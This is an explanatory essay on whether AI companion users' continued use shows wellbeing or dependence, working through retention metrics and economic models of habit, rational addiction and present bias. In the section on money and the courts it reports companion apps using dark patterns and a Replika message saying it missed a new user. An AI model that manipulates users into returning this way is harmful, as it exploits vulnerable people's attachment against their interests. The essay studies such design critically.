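# Does Long-Run Retention of AI Companion Users Indicate Wellbeing or Dependence?

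## What retention measures, and the two readings of a user who returns

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are conversational AI products that people use mainly for company, emotional support or role-play. The companies that make them measure retention, which is the share of new users who are still active after a month or a year. They commonly take high retention as a sign that the product is worth having.

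A person might talk to a companion chatbot for about 45 minutes every evening for a year. She may be better off for it if she goes to bed calmer and would choose to sign up again. Or she may have decided to cut down, failed, and stopped calling the sister she used to talk to at that hour. The company's usage log would look the same in both cases. We would need to know more before counting her continued use as evidence of wellbeing (how her life is going) or of dependence, meaning use that continues beyond what she would choose in advance, or because earlier use has made going without it worse.

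She is an unusual user. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public use and attitudes, found that 20.2% of respondents had ever tried a companion platform. Of those respondents, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily, or about 1.5% of the whole sample.

### Where people go for company

Most people who talk to an AI for company use an assistant chatbot rather than a companion chatbot. An assistant chatbot is a general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that people use mainly for tasks and information. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who use text-based AI socially. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion, 19.7% named a dedicated app, and the rest named a chatbot inside a social media platform.

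This makes retention figures hard to use. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, deliberately covers only apps marketed for companionship, and retention figures for such apps likewise miss most of the companionship people get from AI. Figures for an assistant include too much, because they count a user who returns to fix a spreadsheet the same way as one who returns for company.

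Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on how the question is worded. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the share at 27% of American adult internet users, but it counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely. In Britain, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had done so in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily.

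### Retention, churn and the rest

Suppose 1,000 people join a companion app in the same month, and nobody who leaves comes back.

| Months since joining | Still active | Retention | Churn over the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 548 | 55% | 45% |
| 6 | 103 | 10% | 13% |
| 12 | 79 | 8% | 2% |

Retention is the share of the original 1,000 users who are still active at a given time. Churn is the share of last month's active users who were not active this month, and the return rate is the share who were. By the end of the year, this app's monthly return rate is about 98%. Companies define "active" differently (opening the app, sending a message, paying). Some also count only people who are active on day 30, while others count anyone active on day 30 or later, which gives a higher number for the same people.

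In this example, monthly churn falls from 45% to 2% without anyone growing more attached to the product. The group starts with 900 people who each have a one in two chance of leaving in any month and 100 who each have a one in fifty chance. Most of the 900 soon leave, so the users who remain are increasingly those who were unlikely to leave from the start. Economists call this change in who is left sorting. It can flatten a retention curve, and so look like growing attachment, even when no individual's behaviour changes.

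The daily-to-monthly active ratio divides the number of people who use the product on an average day by the number who use it at least once in the month. If about 40 of the 79 survivors open the app on a typical day, the ratio is about 0.5. This could happen if everyone opened it every other day, or if 39 people opened it every day and 40 opened it once a month. In the second case, a worry about dependence would concern only the 39 daily users.

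Tenure is how long a person has been a user. The respondents in *Self-Expansion Through AI* had created their companions 19 months earlier on average, though the spread is so wide that a few very long-standing users must be pulling the average up. They spent about five and a half hours a week with their companions, the source of the three quarters of an hour in the opening example.

The Elon report charts how long "the relationships" have existed, with 34% under a year, 48% at one to two years and 17% at three or more. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which contains the questionnaire and full tables for the same survey, shows that the question asked how long people had been interacting with AI, so time spent using it to draft emails would count. Surveys of current users also miss everyone who has left, and some require a minimum period of use. *Digital Companionship*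 (2025), which compared 101 ChatGPT users with 101 Replika users, admitted only people with at least a month of use at more than three hours a week.

### From choice to benefit

The step from "she keeps coming back" to "it is good for her" rests on revealed preference, the inference from what people choose to what they prefer, which economists trace to Paul Samuelson in 1938. She could have rung her sister, read a book or gone to sleep, but she opened the app, so she judged it the best of these options. She may also have paid for it. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* gives typical fees of $10 to $20 a month for the apps that charge for extra features. A year of making this choice every day looks like strong evidence, and the inference leaves the judgement to the user rather than to a researcher.

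Her preference is evidence of benefit, though, only if the choice matches what she wants on reflection and the alternatives are still roughly as good as they were. Economists have formal models of how each condition can fail. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on social media, treat the two failures as the two components of addiction.

One is habit formation, which means that using something today raises the desire to use it tomorrow. This can happen because the product gets better with use, as when a chatbot has stored a year of someone's circumstances and can pick up where the last conversation ended. It can also happen because the alternatives get worse, as when the user's sister stops expecting a call. If the user returns on day 300, her choice shows that chatting is better for her than not chatting, given the previous 299 days. To claim that the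 product benefited her, we would also need to know that starting was better than never having started, which her choice doesn't show.

The other is a self-control problem. On Sunday she plans to spend twenty minutes with the companion on Monday, but then she stays for ninety. The plan and the longer session are both her choices, and they conflict. Economists usually treat the plan as her preference and the ninety minutes as a lapse, on the grounds that people plan more sensibly when the temptation is not in front of them. This judgement is contestable, since on Sunday she may have forgotten how bad Monday evenings are.

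Kirk and colleagues use a related distinction from psychology between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually move together, but people can go on seeking something they enjoy less and less. Retention shows that users keep seeking the experience, but it provides very little evidence about how much they enjoy it.

### Three things people call dependence

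A strong habit can do good. People who run every morning feel restless when an injury stops them, and few would call that a problem. Allcott and colleagues argue that forming a habit around a digital product need not on its own leave anyone worse off, because the habit can reflect learning or an investment that brings later benefits. If the year of evening conversations has made the user steadier and the chatbot more useful to her, she is better off for the habit.

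Use beyond what a person would choose in advance is the core of dependence, but a person who uses a product this way would not necessarily be better off without it. For social media, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20.3 billion a year, and they cite estimates that individual platforms provide from $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value a year. If these figures are roughly right, many people overuse something that is still worth having and would benefit from using it less.

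People can also freely choose use that harms them. For example, a user might plan to spend forty-five minutes with her companion, stick to that limit, and have no wish to cut down, yet lose touch with her sister over the year because the companion takes up time they would have spent together. Researchers call this loss of other activities displacement. An economist would find no self-control problem here. A commitment device, such as a time cap she could not immediately override, would not help because she would set it at forty-five minutes.

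Everyday speech doesn't distinguish between these, and neither do many questionnaires. Scales of problematic use combine answers about preoccupation, loss of control and conflict with the rest of life into one score. In the experiment behind *Digital addiction*, 84% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one component of moderate addiction to their phones, from a list that included using the phone to relax before sleep. Only 19% felt that their phone made their life worse. Asking people what they would miss has a similar weakness, because people can miss a harmful habit such as smoking as well as a good friend. In the Elon University survey, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Users themselves seem unsure, as 20% had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

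### Money and the courts

The difference matters commercially because subscription businesses depend on users who stay. At the fees above, a user who pays for a year brings in $120 to $240, compared with $10 to $20 from one who leaves after a month. Investors tend to look for a retention curve that flattens out and read it as proof that the product meets a lasting need. This inference again relies on revealed preference and all of its assumptions.

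It also gives companies a reason to design apps that bring users back. The law researcher Claire Boine told the journal Nature, in the article that Scientific American republished, that within two minutes of downloading Replika she received a message saying it missed her and offering a selfie. *Playing Games with My Heart* found substantial use of dark patterns (interface designs that steer people towards things they would not otherwise do), along with game-like features, across the five apps it examined.

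Courts have begun to treat design that keeps users coming back as a harm, so far in cases about social media. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a 20-year-old woman said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On March 25, 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and awarded her $3 million (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The jury recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The judge denied the companies a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, maintaining that no single app can explain teenage mental health, and Google said that YouTube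 would appeal too. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

### How researchers measure wellbeing

Three questionnaires recur in research on chatbots and wellbeing. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures loneliness with questions such as how often a person feels left out or lacks companionship. The full version has 20 questions and is scored from 20 to 80, with higher scores for lonelier people. Many studies use a short form of three or eight questions. The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, measures how much of the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a scale from 0 to 100. The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is much broader, with 54 questions on relationships, meaning, mastery, autonomy, optimism and other areas. It also has a ten-question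 short form. A chatbot could well change a person's score on one of these questionnaires without changing the others. For example, someone might feel less lonely in the evenings without having any more friends.

Because the scales have different ranges, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If a group's WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is 1.8 points, less than half the gain from moving one answer up one step.

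Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their social media use by nearly an hour a day and found that overall wellbeing rose by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. They put this gain at 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. The same average could result if everyone improved very slightly, or if one person in ten improved by 0.9 standard deviations, a large change, and nobody else changed.

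## Economic models in which returning is the user's best choice

In several economic models, returning to a companion chatbot is a user's best choice at the time. In the simplest, she returns because she has learned that she likes it. In the others, her past use has changed how much the next conversation is worth to her. Economists developed these models for music, cigarettes and heroin, but much the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

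### Trying it and finding out

The economist Phillip Nelson introduced the term "experience good" in 1970 for a product whose value people can judge only by using it. A companion chatbot is a clear example, since few people could predict from an advertisement whether they would like confiding in one.

Suppose one newcomer in five would gain the equivalent of $10 a week from a companion app, compared with how she spends her evenings now, and the other four would each lose $5 a week. No newcomer knows in advance which group she is in, but one week is enough to find out. The trial week costs her $2 on average. But if the app suits her, staying for the remaining 51 weeks of the year gains her another $510, and a one in five chance of that is worth $102. So every newcomer should try the app, and four in five should leave after a week.

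Retention in this example drops to 20% and stays there. Everyone who remains is better off with the app, and the 80% who left made no mistake by trying it. The many people in the British survey who had used a companion platform only once or twice may also have been trying it out and deciding to leave. When a week is too short to be sure, most of the mistakes will probably be made by people who leave an app that would have helped them, because someone who quits after an unlucky start learns nothing more about the app, while someone who stays by mistake keeps getting evidence that she should go.

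The model's weak point is that a person can learn only some of the product's effects by using it. She will know within a week whether the conversations are pleasant, but not whether her sister will still be calling in a year, and if the calls do stop, she may not connect that to the product. Another assumption is that use doesn't change the product's value. Under that assumption, a user who lost her phone for a month would go straight back to her old level of use, because her earlier sessions gave her only information.

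### Habits that build something

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain why people who hear more good music come to want more of it, without assuming that their tastes change. In their account, a listener wants music appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Earlier listening builds that skill, so an hour at a concert yields more appreciation. Each unit of appreciation then takes her less time, so she chooses more of it.

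They write the cost of one more unit of appreciation as

cost = w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now has made her better at it. A beginner gets little from an hour, so her MP is low, but part of what she is doing is investing. This is why it can make sense to sit through concerts that aren't yet much fun.

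A companion chatbot would work in a similar way if the user wants a helpful conversation. At first, such a conversation takes her 45 minutes, much of it spent explaining who her sister is and why they fell out. By spring, the chatbot has stored that background and she has become better at saying what is bothering her, so an equally helpful conversation takes 20 minutes. Her total time rises only if she has more than 2.25 times as many of these conversations as before. Stigler and Becker make the same point about music, where hours of listening can fall while appreciation grows. A company that tracks minutes of use might therefore mistake a growing benefit for a loss of interest.

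A music listener's capital is her skill, which she can take to any concert hall, but much of a chatbot user's capital is a record on a company's servers. If she moved to a rival, she would have to tell the new chatbot about her sister from scratch. She may therefore stay partly to avoid starting over, even if the rival is better.

Stigler and Becker list "close contact with some persons" beside cigarettes, alcohol and heroin as things that people come to crave through exposure. They call a habit harmful when use runs the capital down. A heroin user needs more heroin to get the same euphoria, so her use can rise while the euphoria falls. They also propose that an observer could distinguish beneficial habits from harmful ones by how people respond to price, which should be more strongly when the habit is beneficial. Becker's later work undercuts this test, which would otherwise be convenient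 for a subscription app.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put beneficial and harmful habits into one model. A person's utility at any moment, u(c, S), depends on how much she uses the product now, c, and on a stock of past use, S. (It also depends on everything else she buys, which can stay in the background here.) The stock changes according to

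dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. If she chats for 45 minutes a day and 2% of the stock fades each day, the stock grows until the daily loss equals 45 minutes, which happens at 2,250. If she then stops, half of it is gone in about 35 days.

She knows this equation and chooses the path of future use that maximizes her total lifetime utility, with later utility discounted at rate σ. The full price of a session is its money price adjusted for its effect on her future utility through S. A harmful stock raises the full price, and a beneficial stock lowers it.

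Becker and Murphy call a product potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads her to use more later. They show that, near a steady level of use, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) · u_cS > −u_SS

and they call the property adjacent complementarity. The term u_cS is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of an extra minute of use, which is the pull of the habit. The term u_SS is negative. It measures how quickly further additions to a harmful stock become more damaging, or further additions to a beneficial one become less useful, and this gives someone who looks ahead a reason to hold back.

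With a discount rate of 0.05 a year, u_cS = 1 and u_SS = −0.8, the left side is 1.05 if the stock fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the product is addictive. If the stock fades at only 0.1 a year, the left side is 0.25, and the user responds to a larger stock by using the product less, even though each session has become more attractive. Slow fading makes her more careful because the consequences last longer. For the same reason, people who discount the future heavily are more prone to harmful habits.

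The condition does not depend on the sign of u_S, which indicates whether the stock makes the user's life better or worse. Becker and Murphy point this out, and it explains why usage logs can look the same for a user who benefits and one who doesn't.

For a companion chatbot, S could stand for several things.

| What past use builds up | Why it makes the next chat more attractive | Sign of u_S | If she stops |
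|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's memory of her | She has less to explain | Positive | Stays until someone deletes it |
| Rapport, and her skill in using it | Talking comes more easily | Positive | Fades over weeks or months |
| Lost contact with other people | She has fewer alternatives | Negative | Shrinks only as she rebuilds friendships |

The same user may well have all of these at once, in which case the sign of the net effect depends on which effect is larger. Tolerance is the one effect that distinguishes a harmful stock from a beneficial one. The same 45 minutes leave her less satisfied than they did a year ago, because she is lonelier when she starts, yet she wants them more. A researcher would have to ask her how satisfied she is to detect tolerance, because her minutes of use need not change.

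### Getting hooked, and stopping all at once

Use is steady only when the minutes she chooses replace the part of the stock that fades, so that c = δS. With strong habits, there can be more than one steady level. Suppose use is steady at 10 minutes a day with a stock of 500, and at 45 minutes a day with a stock of 2,250. The lower level is unstable. At a stock of 450, she would need 9 minutes a day to maintain it but chooses fewer, so the stock shrinks and her use falls towards zero. At 550, she chooses more than the 11 minutes needed, so the stock grows and her use rises until it settles at 45 minutes a day.

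Few people therefore stay light users of a strongly addictive product. Becker and Murphy give cigarettes and cocaine as examples of products whose consumption clusters near zero and at a high level. A companion app with this property would lose most of its newcomers early and keep a core of daily users, so its retention curve would flatten much as it does in the experience-good model. But unlike in that model, the people who stayed need not be the ones the app suited best. They could have the same tastes as those who left but have started with a slightly higher stock.

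In Becker and Murphy's model, events such as divorce or unemployment can supply that push. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day after a breakup may have built up a stock well above 500 by the time the grief passes. She then settles permanently at 45 minutes a day, although without the breakup she would have tried the app and dropped it. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who started using drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after coming home, but many did not.

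When an app's pull on a user is very strong, quitting gradually no longer makes sense for her. A long session tonight is worth having if she expects to be chatting heavily next month, but worth little if she expects to have stopped. Heavy use and no use are both better than any moderate plan, so a small change in her circumstances can take her from one to the other overnight. Becker and Murphy explain smokers who quit cold turkey this way, and the same reasoning implies that a user who wanted to leave a companion app would delete it rather than cut down by five minutes a week.

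They also have an explanation for people who say they want to stop and can't. On this account, such people are waiting until they find a less painful way to stop, and failed attempts are part of the search. So the woman in the opening example who decided to cut down and failed would not necessarily have a self-control problem. That reading seems strained if she breaks the same resolution every week, and most economists would now use models of temptation instead.

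Even binges can be part of a consistent plan if use builds two stocks that fade at different speeds. Becker and Murphy's example is overeating, in which the appetite for food builds and fades quickly, while weight changes slowly and eventually discourages eating. Someone might likewise talk to a companion for hours a day, grow bored, leave for two months and return once the boredom has worn off. Whether she counted as churned or active would depend on when retention was measured.

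### Unhappy, and still better off continuing

Critics of an earlier version of the theory objected that it implied addicts were happy, though many are miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier without the product. A harmful stock is another reason addicts can be unhappy. Suppose the user in the opening example started chatting in the year after a divorce, and we score each year of her life out of ten.

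| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Every later year | Total if each year counts 80% as much as the one before | Total at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the chatbot | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26.0 | 116 |
| Uses it throughout | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 27.0 | 102 |
| Uses it in year 1, then stops | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 25.7 | 114 |

If she gives each year 80% of the weight of the one before, her best plan is to start and never stop. From the second year on, each year is worth 5 to her. It would have been worth 6 if she had never started, and she may well say so. But stopping now would mean a year at 1 and a year at 4, and she gives the later years at 6 too little weight for them to make up for this.

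At 95% the answer reverses, and she would never start, or would stop if she had. Becker and Murphy consider both women rational because their definition doesn't limit how heavily a person may discount the future. They acknowledge that some economists and philosophers would not call it rational to neglect one's own future. "Better off continuing" therefore means better off as she weighs her life today, and someone who cares about how she will be doing in ten years could reasonably disagree with her.

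Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, notes that if addictive behaviour is one kind of rational choice, it calls for no more government attention than any other purchase. A regulator who accepted this would have no reason to limit a companion app for its users' own sake, but might still limit it to prevent harm to other people.

### The cigarette test and the milk problem

In rational addiction, unlike blind habit, people look ahead. Suppose a company announced that the price of its companion app would double in six months. Someone who valued the app purely as an experience good would keep using it as before until the increase. Someone with a forward-looking habit would start cutting down now, because building up a stock of past use is less worthwhile when she expects to use the app less later. She would do so whether that stock was harmful or beneficial.

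Economists have mostly looked for this in data on cigarettes. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested whether past and future prices affect smoking today. In its simplest form, with a stock that fades completely within a year, the equation behind the test is

use this year = a + θ × (use last year) + βθ × (use next year) − k × (price this year)

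where β is the weight people give next year relative to this one. A positive θ means that past use raises present use. If people ignored the future, β would be zero and next year's smoking would drop out of the equation. Anything that makes a person smoke more in general will raise all three years at once, so researchers use prices in other years to isolate the part of past and future smoking that prices explain. The results tended to support the theory. The long-run response to price was also almost twice the short-run response, as one would expect if a price rise reduces smoking now and a smaller stock then reduces it further.

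In the 1988 model, a stronger habit makes people more responsive to price in the long run, whether the habit is harmful or beneficial. Under this model, a weak response over many years is therefore not the sign of harm that it is in Stigler and Becker's price test.

The lead-consumption test proved too easy to pass. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also looked rationally addictive. On Canadian data, milk looked more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations suggested several causes, including consumption that changes slowly and prices that partly respond to demand. If a country drinks about as much milk each year as the year before, next year's consumption will predict this year's even if nobody plans ahead. Chatbot usage logs would have the same problem. A nurse who chats after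 every night shift will chat this week and next, and the test could easily count this as evidence of planning ahead when it only reflects her work schedule.

The theory's defenders have two good replies. The first is to use price changes that people know about in advance. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, agreed that the earlier results were very fragile, but found that smoking fell after American states passed cigarette tax increases and before the increases took effect. The second is to correct the equation. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, point out that infinitely many paths of consumption satisfy the usual equation, and all but one of them eventually explode. They replaced next year's consumption with next year's price and reanalyzed the Canadian data. A higher price next year went with less smoking this year (coefficient −0.140,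 standard error 0.015). For milk, eggs and oranges, they could not distinguish the effect of next year's price from zero. The corrected test therefore no longer classes milk as an addiction, but the milk estimate (0.285, standard error 0.169) is too uncertain to show that the effect is small or to prove that milk drinkers ignore the future.

Smokers, then, probably do look ahead to some extent. Becker and Murphy had already cited an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, smoking per person was 34% lower than it would otherwise have been, which is hard to explain if smokers care only about the present. Foresight may vary between people, though. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones, which would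 matter for apps with many teenage users.

People who look ahead can also choose badly. In Gruber and Köszegi's version of the model, people anticipate the future but still give in to temptation. As Dragone and Raggi acknowledge, its solution has the same form as the original's, so there is no sharp way to tell the two models apart using the data. A smoker who cuts down before a tax rise might be following the best plan for her life, or she might be smoking far more than she would like and be glad that the tax helps her cut down.

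Two experiments avoid some of these difficulties. In *Do Addicts Behave Rationally?*, Fehr and Zych (1998) gave people in a laboratory a task whose payoffs were structured like an addiction. Because the experimenters had set the payoffs, they knew the best path of consumption, and participants consistently consumed more than that. For apps, the closest evidence is the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who told some participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid to use social media less. Participants correctly predicted that cutting down would have lasting effects on their use. Yet in the weeks before the payments began, they cut back by only 12% of what the rational model predicts, and possibly not at all.

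### What the theory is supposed to explain

Rogeberg (2004), in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, makes a more basic criticism, calling the theory unfalsifiable and its assumptions wildly inaccurate. Economists have derived rising, falling, cyclical and even chaotic patterns of use from versions of it. If almost any pattern fits, then matching the pattern of real addicts is weak evidence that they plan their use as the theory describes. Taken literally, the theory is also implausible, because before deciding whether to open the app tonight, a new user would have to work out her best level of use for every moment of the rest of her life, allowing for future prices and each session's effect on her friendships.

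Economists often defend unrealistic assumptions by saying that people behave as if they were solving the problem in the model, and that a model need only predict well. Rogeberg accepts this defence for prediction, but it does not support Becker and Murphy's further claim that addicts would be unhappier without the product, because that claim is about welfare. If someone behaves as if she were solving one problem while really facing another, her choice may fit the model perfectly and still be bad for her. Similarly, a company that modelled its users as rational planners might forecast next month's active users accurately and still be wrong about whether any of them benefit.

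Becker and Murphy claimed to explain more of addiction's known features than rival approaches did, but not every oddity. In *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005) argue more modestly that theories with plainly false assumptions can be useful for bundling facts together, as long as nobody draws conclusions that go beyond those facts. On this view, the stock equation is a good summary of how use builds on itself, but does not show whether the user is better off. When Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed researchers who had published on the theory, a majority called it a success story for economic reasoning and also thought the evidence for it was weak.

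### Learning too late

In Becker and Murphy's model, a person knows from the start what the product will do to her. Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, removed this assumption, combining the harmful stock with the experience good. In their model, some people are susceptible to addiction and others can use the product safely, and a person can find out which kind she is only by using it. But that use also adds to the stock, and by the time she learns that she is susceptible, she may be past the point at which stopping is worthwhile.

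Suppose 100 people consider a companion app. Ninety of them would gain $100 from it over time, and ten would become hooked and lose $600. If they know only that one person in ten is susceptible, each can expect to gain $30 on average, so all of them start. After a year, 60 of the 90 have got what they wanted and moved on. The other 30 still use the app, as do all ten who became hooked. Opening the app tonight is the best choice available to each of these 40 users, even though a quarter of them, the ten who became hooked, wish they had never downloaded it.

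Regret in this model comes from bad luck rather than weak will, and better information would help. If one person in five were susceptible, starting would lose the average person $40, and an honest warning would keep everyone away. When the risk is one in ten, a general warning changes nothing because the gamble is still worth taking. A reliable way to tell people beforehand whether they are susceptible would protect the ten in every 100 who are, without harming the other 90, whereas a cap on everyone's use would reduce the benefit to people the app was helping.

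## Economic models in which people return more than they would choose to

Some models assume that a user does what she thinks best each evening, even if she learns too late that an app is bad for her. In others, she opens the app more often, or stays longer, than she would choose if she could decide in advance or foresee how she would feel. She may be impatient or wrong about her future tastes, or she may respond to a cue before thinking. These problems call for different remedies, and economists disagree about how to judge her welfare.

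### Present bias

In 1997, the economist David Laibson used a simple formula to describe people who fail to carry out their own plans. A person values her life from now on as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is her utility now and u₁, u₂ and so on are her utility in later periods. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and β reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. If β is 1, she is the consistent planner of the rational addiction model. If it is less than 1, she has present bias, meaning that she gives extra weight to the immediate moment.

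Suppose an extra hour with a companion chatbot gives a user a benefit of 10 on Monday night and a harm of 12 on Tuesday, because she is tired and missed her sister's call. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. On Sunday, both the benefit and the harm are in the future, so she values the hour at 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4 and plans to stop on time. On Monday night, the benefit is immediate, so she values the hour at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 and stays, although she has learned nothing new since Sunday.

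Ordinary impatience would not produce this reversal. If she instead gave each day 70% of the weight of the day before, the hour would look worthwhile on Sunday too (7 − 5.9 = 1.1), so she would plan to stay and then stay.

Gruber and Köszegi combine Laibson's formula with Becker and Murphy's habit stock. In their model, each broken plan adds to the stock, which makes the next plan harder to keep.

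Gruber and Köszegi could not use price data to distinguish this model from Becker and Murphy's, so they rely on evidence about broken plans. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. More than half of serious attempts to quit fail within a week. Gruber and Köszegi accept that these smokers might still be looking for an easier way to stop, as Becker and Murphy would say. But because the average smoker tries to quit every eight and a half months, they find it implausible that people learn so slowly.

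They also distinguish aids to quitting from commitment devices. An aid makes it easier to go without, so anyone who wants to stop might use one, while a commitment device makes using less attractive. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Someone whose preferences stay consistent over time has no reason to do this, since she could just smoke less. For a chatbot user, arranging to call her sister at nine each evening would be an aid. Giving a friend the password to her account would be a commitment device, and only that would be good evidence of a self-control problem.

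### Naivety

In *Doing It Now or Later* and subsequent work, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin asked how much it matters whether people know about their own present bias. They call a person sophisticated if she fully expects to be tempted in future and naive if she expects to keep to her plans. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (2002) applies the distinction to addiction, in a model where a person decides in each period only whether to use the product.

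The trap arises because past use makes every day worse, and makes days without the product worse by a larger amount. Suppose that for a new user, a day with the app is worth 10 and a day without it is worth 0. Each unit of habit stock takes 2 off a day with the app and 5 off a day without it. Once her stock reaches 2, a day with the app is worth 6 and a day without it is worth −10. She enjoys the app less than she did at first, but the gap between using it and not using it has grown from 10 to 16.

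Naive users can keep using an app because they repeatedly put off quitting. Suppose a user loses 20 units of wellbeing on the day she quits, and each day she delays loses her 1 unit the following day. A consistent planner quits at once, because she would rather lose 20 than 21. A user with a β of 0.9 compares 20 for quitting today with 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 for quitting tomorrow, so she decides to quit tomorrow. If she is naive, she believes she will do it, but the next day she makes the same comparison and delays again. After a year, she has lost 365 units to avoid losing 20, even though she never decided to keep the app.

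A sophisticated user with the same present bias knows that if she puts off quitting until tomorrow, she may never quit. She is willing to wait two days, which she values at 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, but not three, which she values at 0.9 × 23 = 20.7. She will therefore quit within two days.

Awareness can also do harm, because someone who expects to give in later has less reason to resist now. If she is convinced that she will end up hooked whatever she does, she may as well start. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this fatalism is unlikely when the temptation is strongest early in life and later fades, because she can then foresee not wanting the product. In that version of the model, youth or a divorce can lead anyone into addiction, but the addiction becomes severely harmful only for naive people.

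O'Donoghue and Rabin's "Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences" concludes that, in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severe harm only if people are at least partly unaware of them. If this holds for companion apps, a user's forecast of her own use would be very informative about whether that use is harmful. A year of heavy use that she predicted would be less worrying than a year in which she kept expecting to stop. The users in most trouble may also show no interest in a time limit, because they don't expect to need one.

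### How long temptation lasts

Laibson's formula doesn't say how long "now" is. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, estimates this for an American app that sells an 80-part drama in one-minute episodes. In Bao's model, a viewer who is deciding whether to continue values each upcoming minute at

x + κ if it falls within the next χ minutes, and x if it comes later

where x is what the minute is really worth to her, κ is temptation and χ is how long the temptation lasts. As she watches, the tempting stretch moves forward with her, so the next episode is always inside it.

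Viewers pay with tokens, which are cheaper in large packages, so a viewer who repeatedly buys the smallest package seems to have expected each time to stop soon. From these purchases, Bao infers that paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51. People might also buy small packages while deciding whether they like the drama, so Bao looks separately at viewers who were still buying the smallest packages between episodes 40 and 70, when they knew the series well, and finds that they also systematically overspent.

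Temptation lasted 6.6 minutes on average and added 18.5 cents to the apparent value of each minute. Apart from habit, the average minute was worth slightly less to viewers than what else they could have done. When habit formation, which the model also includes, is counted, viewers gained $0.21 each from the series, compared with the $0.74 they would have gained without temptation.

Episode length matters in this model because many people's temptation fades before a seven-minute episode ends. In deciding whether to start one, they are less swayed by temptation when judging its last few minutes. Bao estimates that lengthening episodes from one minute to seven would raise the average viewer's gain to $0.30.

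A chatbot's reply takes seconds to read, so a conversation divides an evening into even smaller decisions than a short drama does. If temptation works the same way there, a user could spend 90 minutes with a companion without ever considering whether to spend that long. But most chatbots wait for the user to type, and that effort may give her more chances to stop than a video that plays by itself. A study of short dramas can't show how large the effect is for chatbots.

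Companies have little reason to fix this on their own. Bao simulated removing the smallest token package, setting a default time limit and requiring a break before each purchase. All three changes left viewers better off but reduced the platform's profits.

### Projection bias

People can also overuse a product because they misjudge how their tastes will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. If her current state is s′ and her future state will be s, a person predicts that consuming c will give her

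(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

where u is her true utility. With α at 0, she predicts correctly. With α at 1, she assumes that her tastes will stay as they are today.

In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to eat a week later. Among workers who would eat it just after lunch, 26% chose something unhealthy if they also chose just after lunch, and 42% did if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Among workers who were hungry at both times, 78% did. The hungry workers knew that they would want less junk food after lunch, but the share choosing it fell only about two thirds of the way from 78% to 26%.

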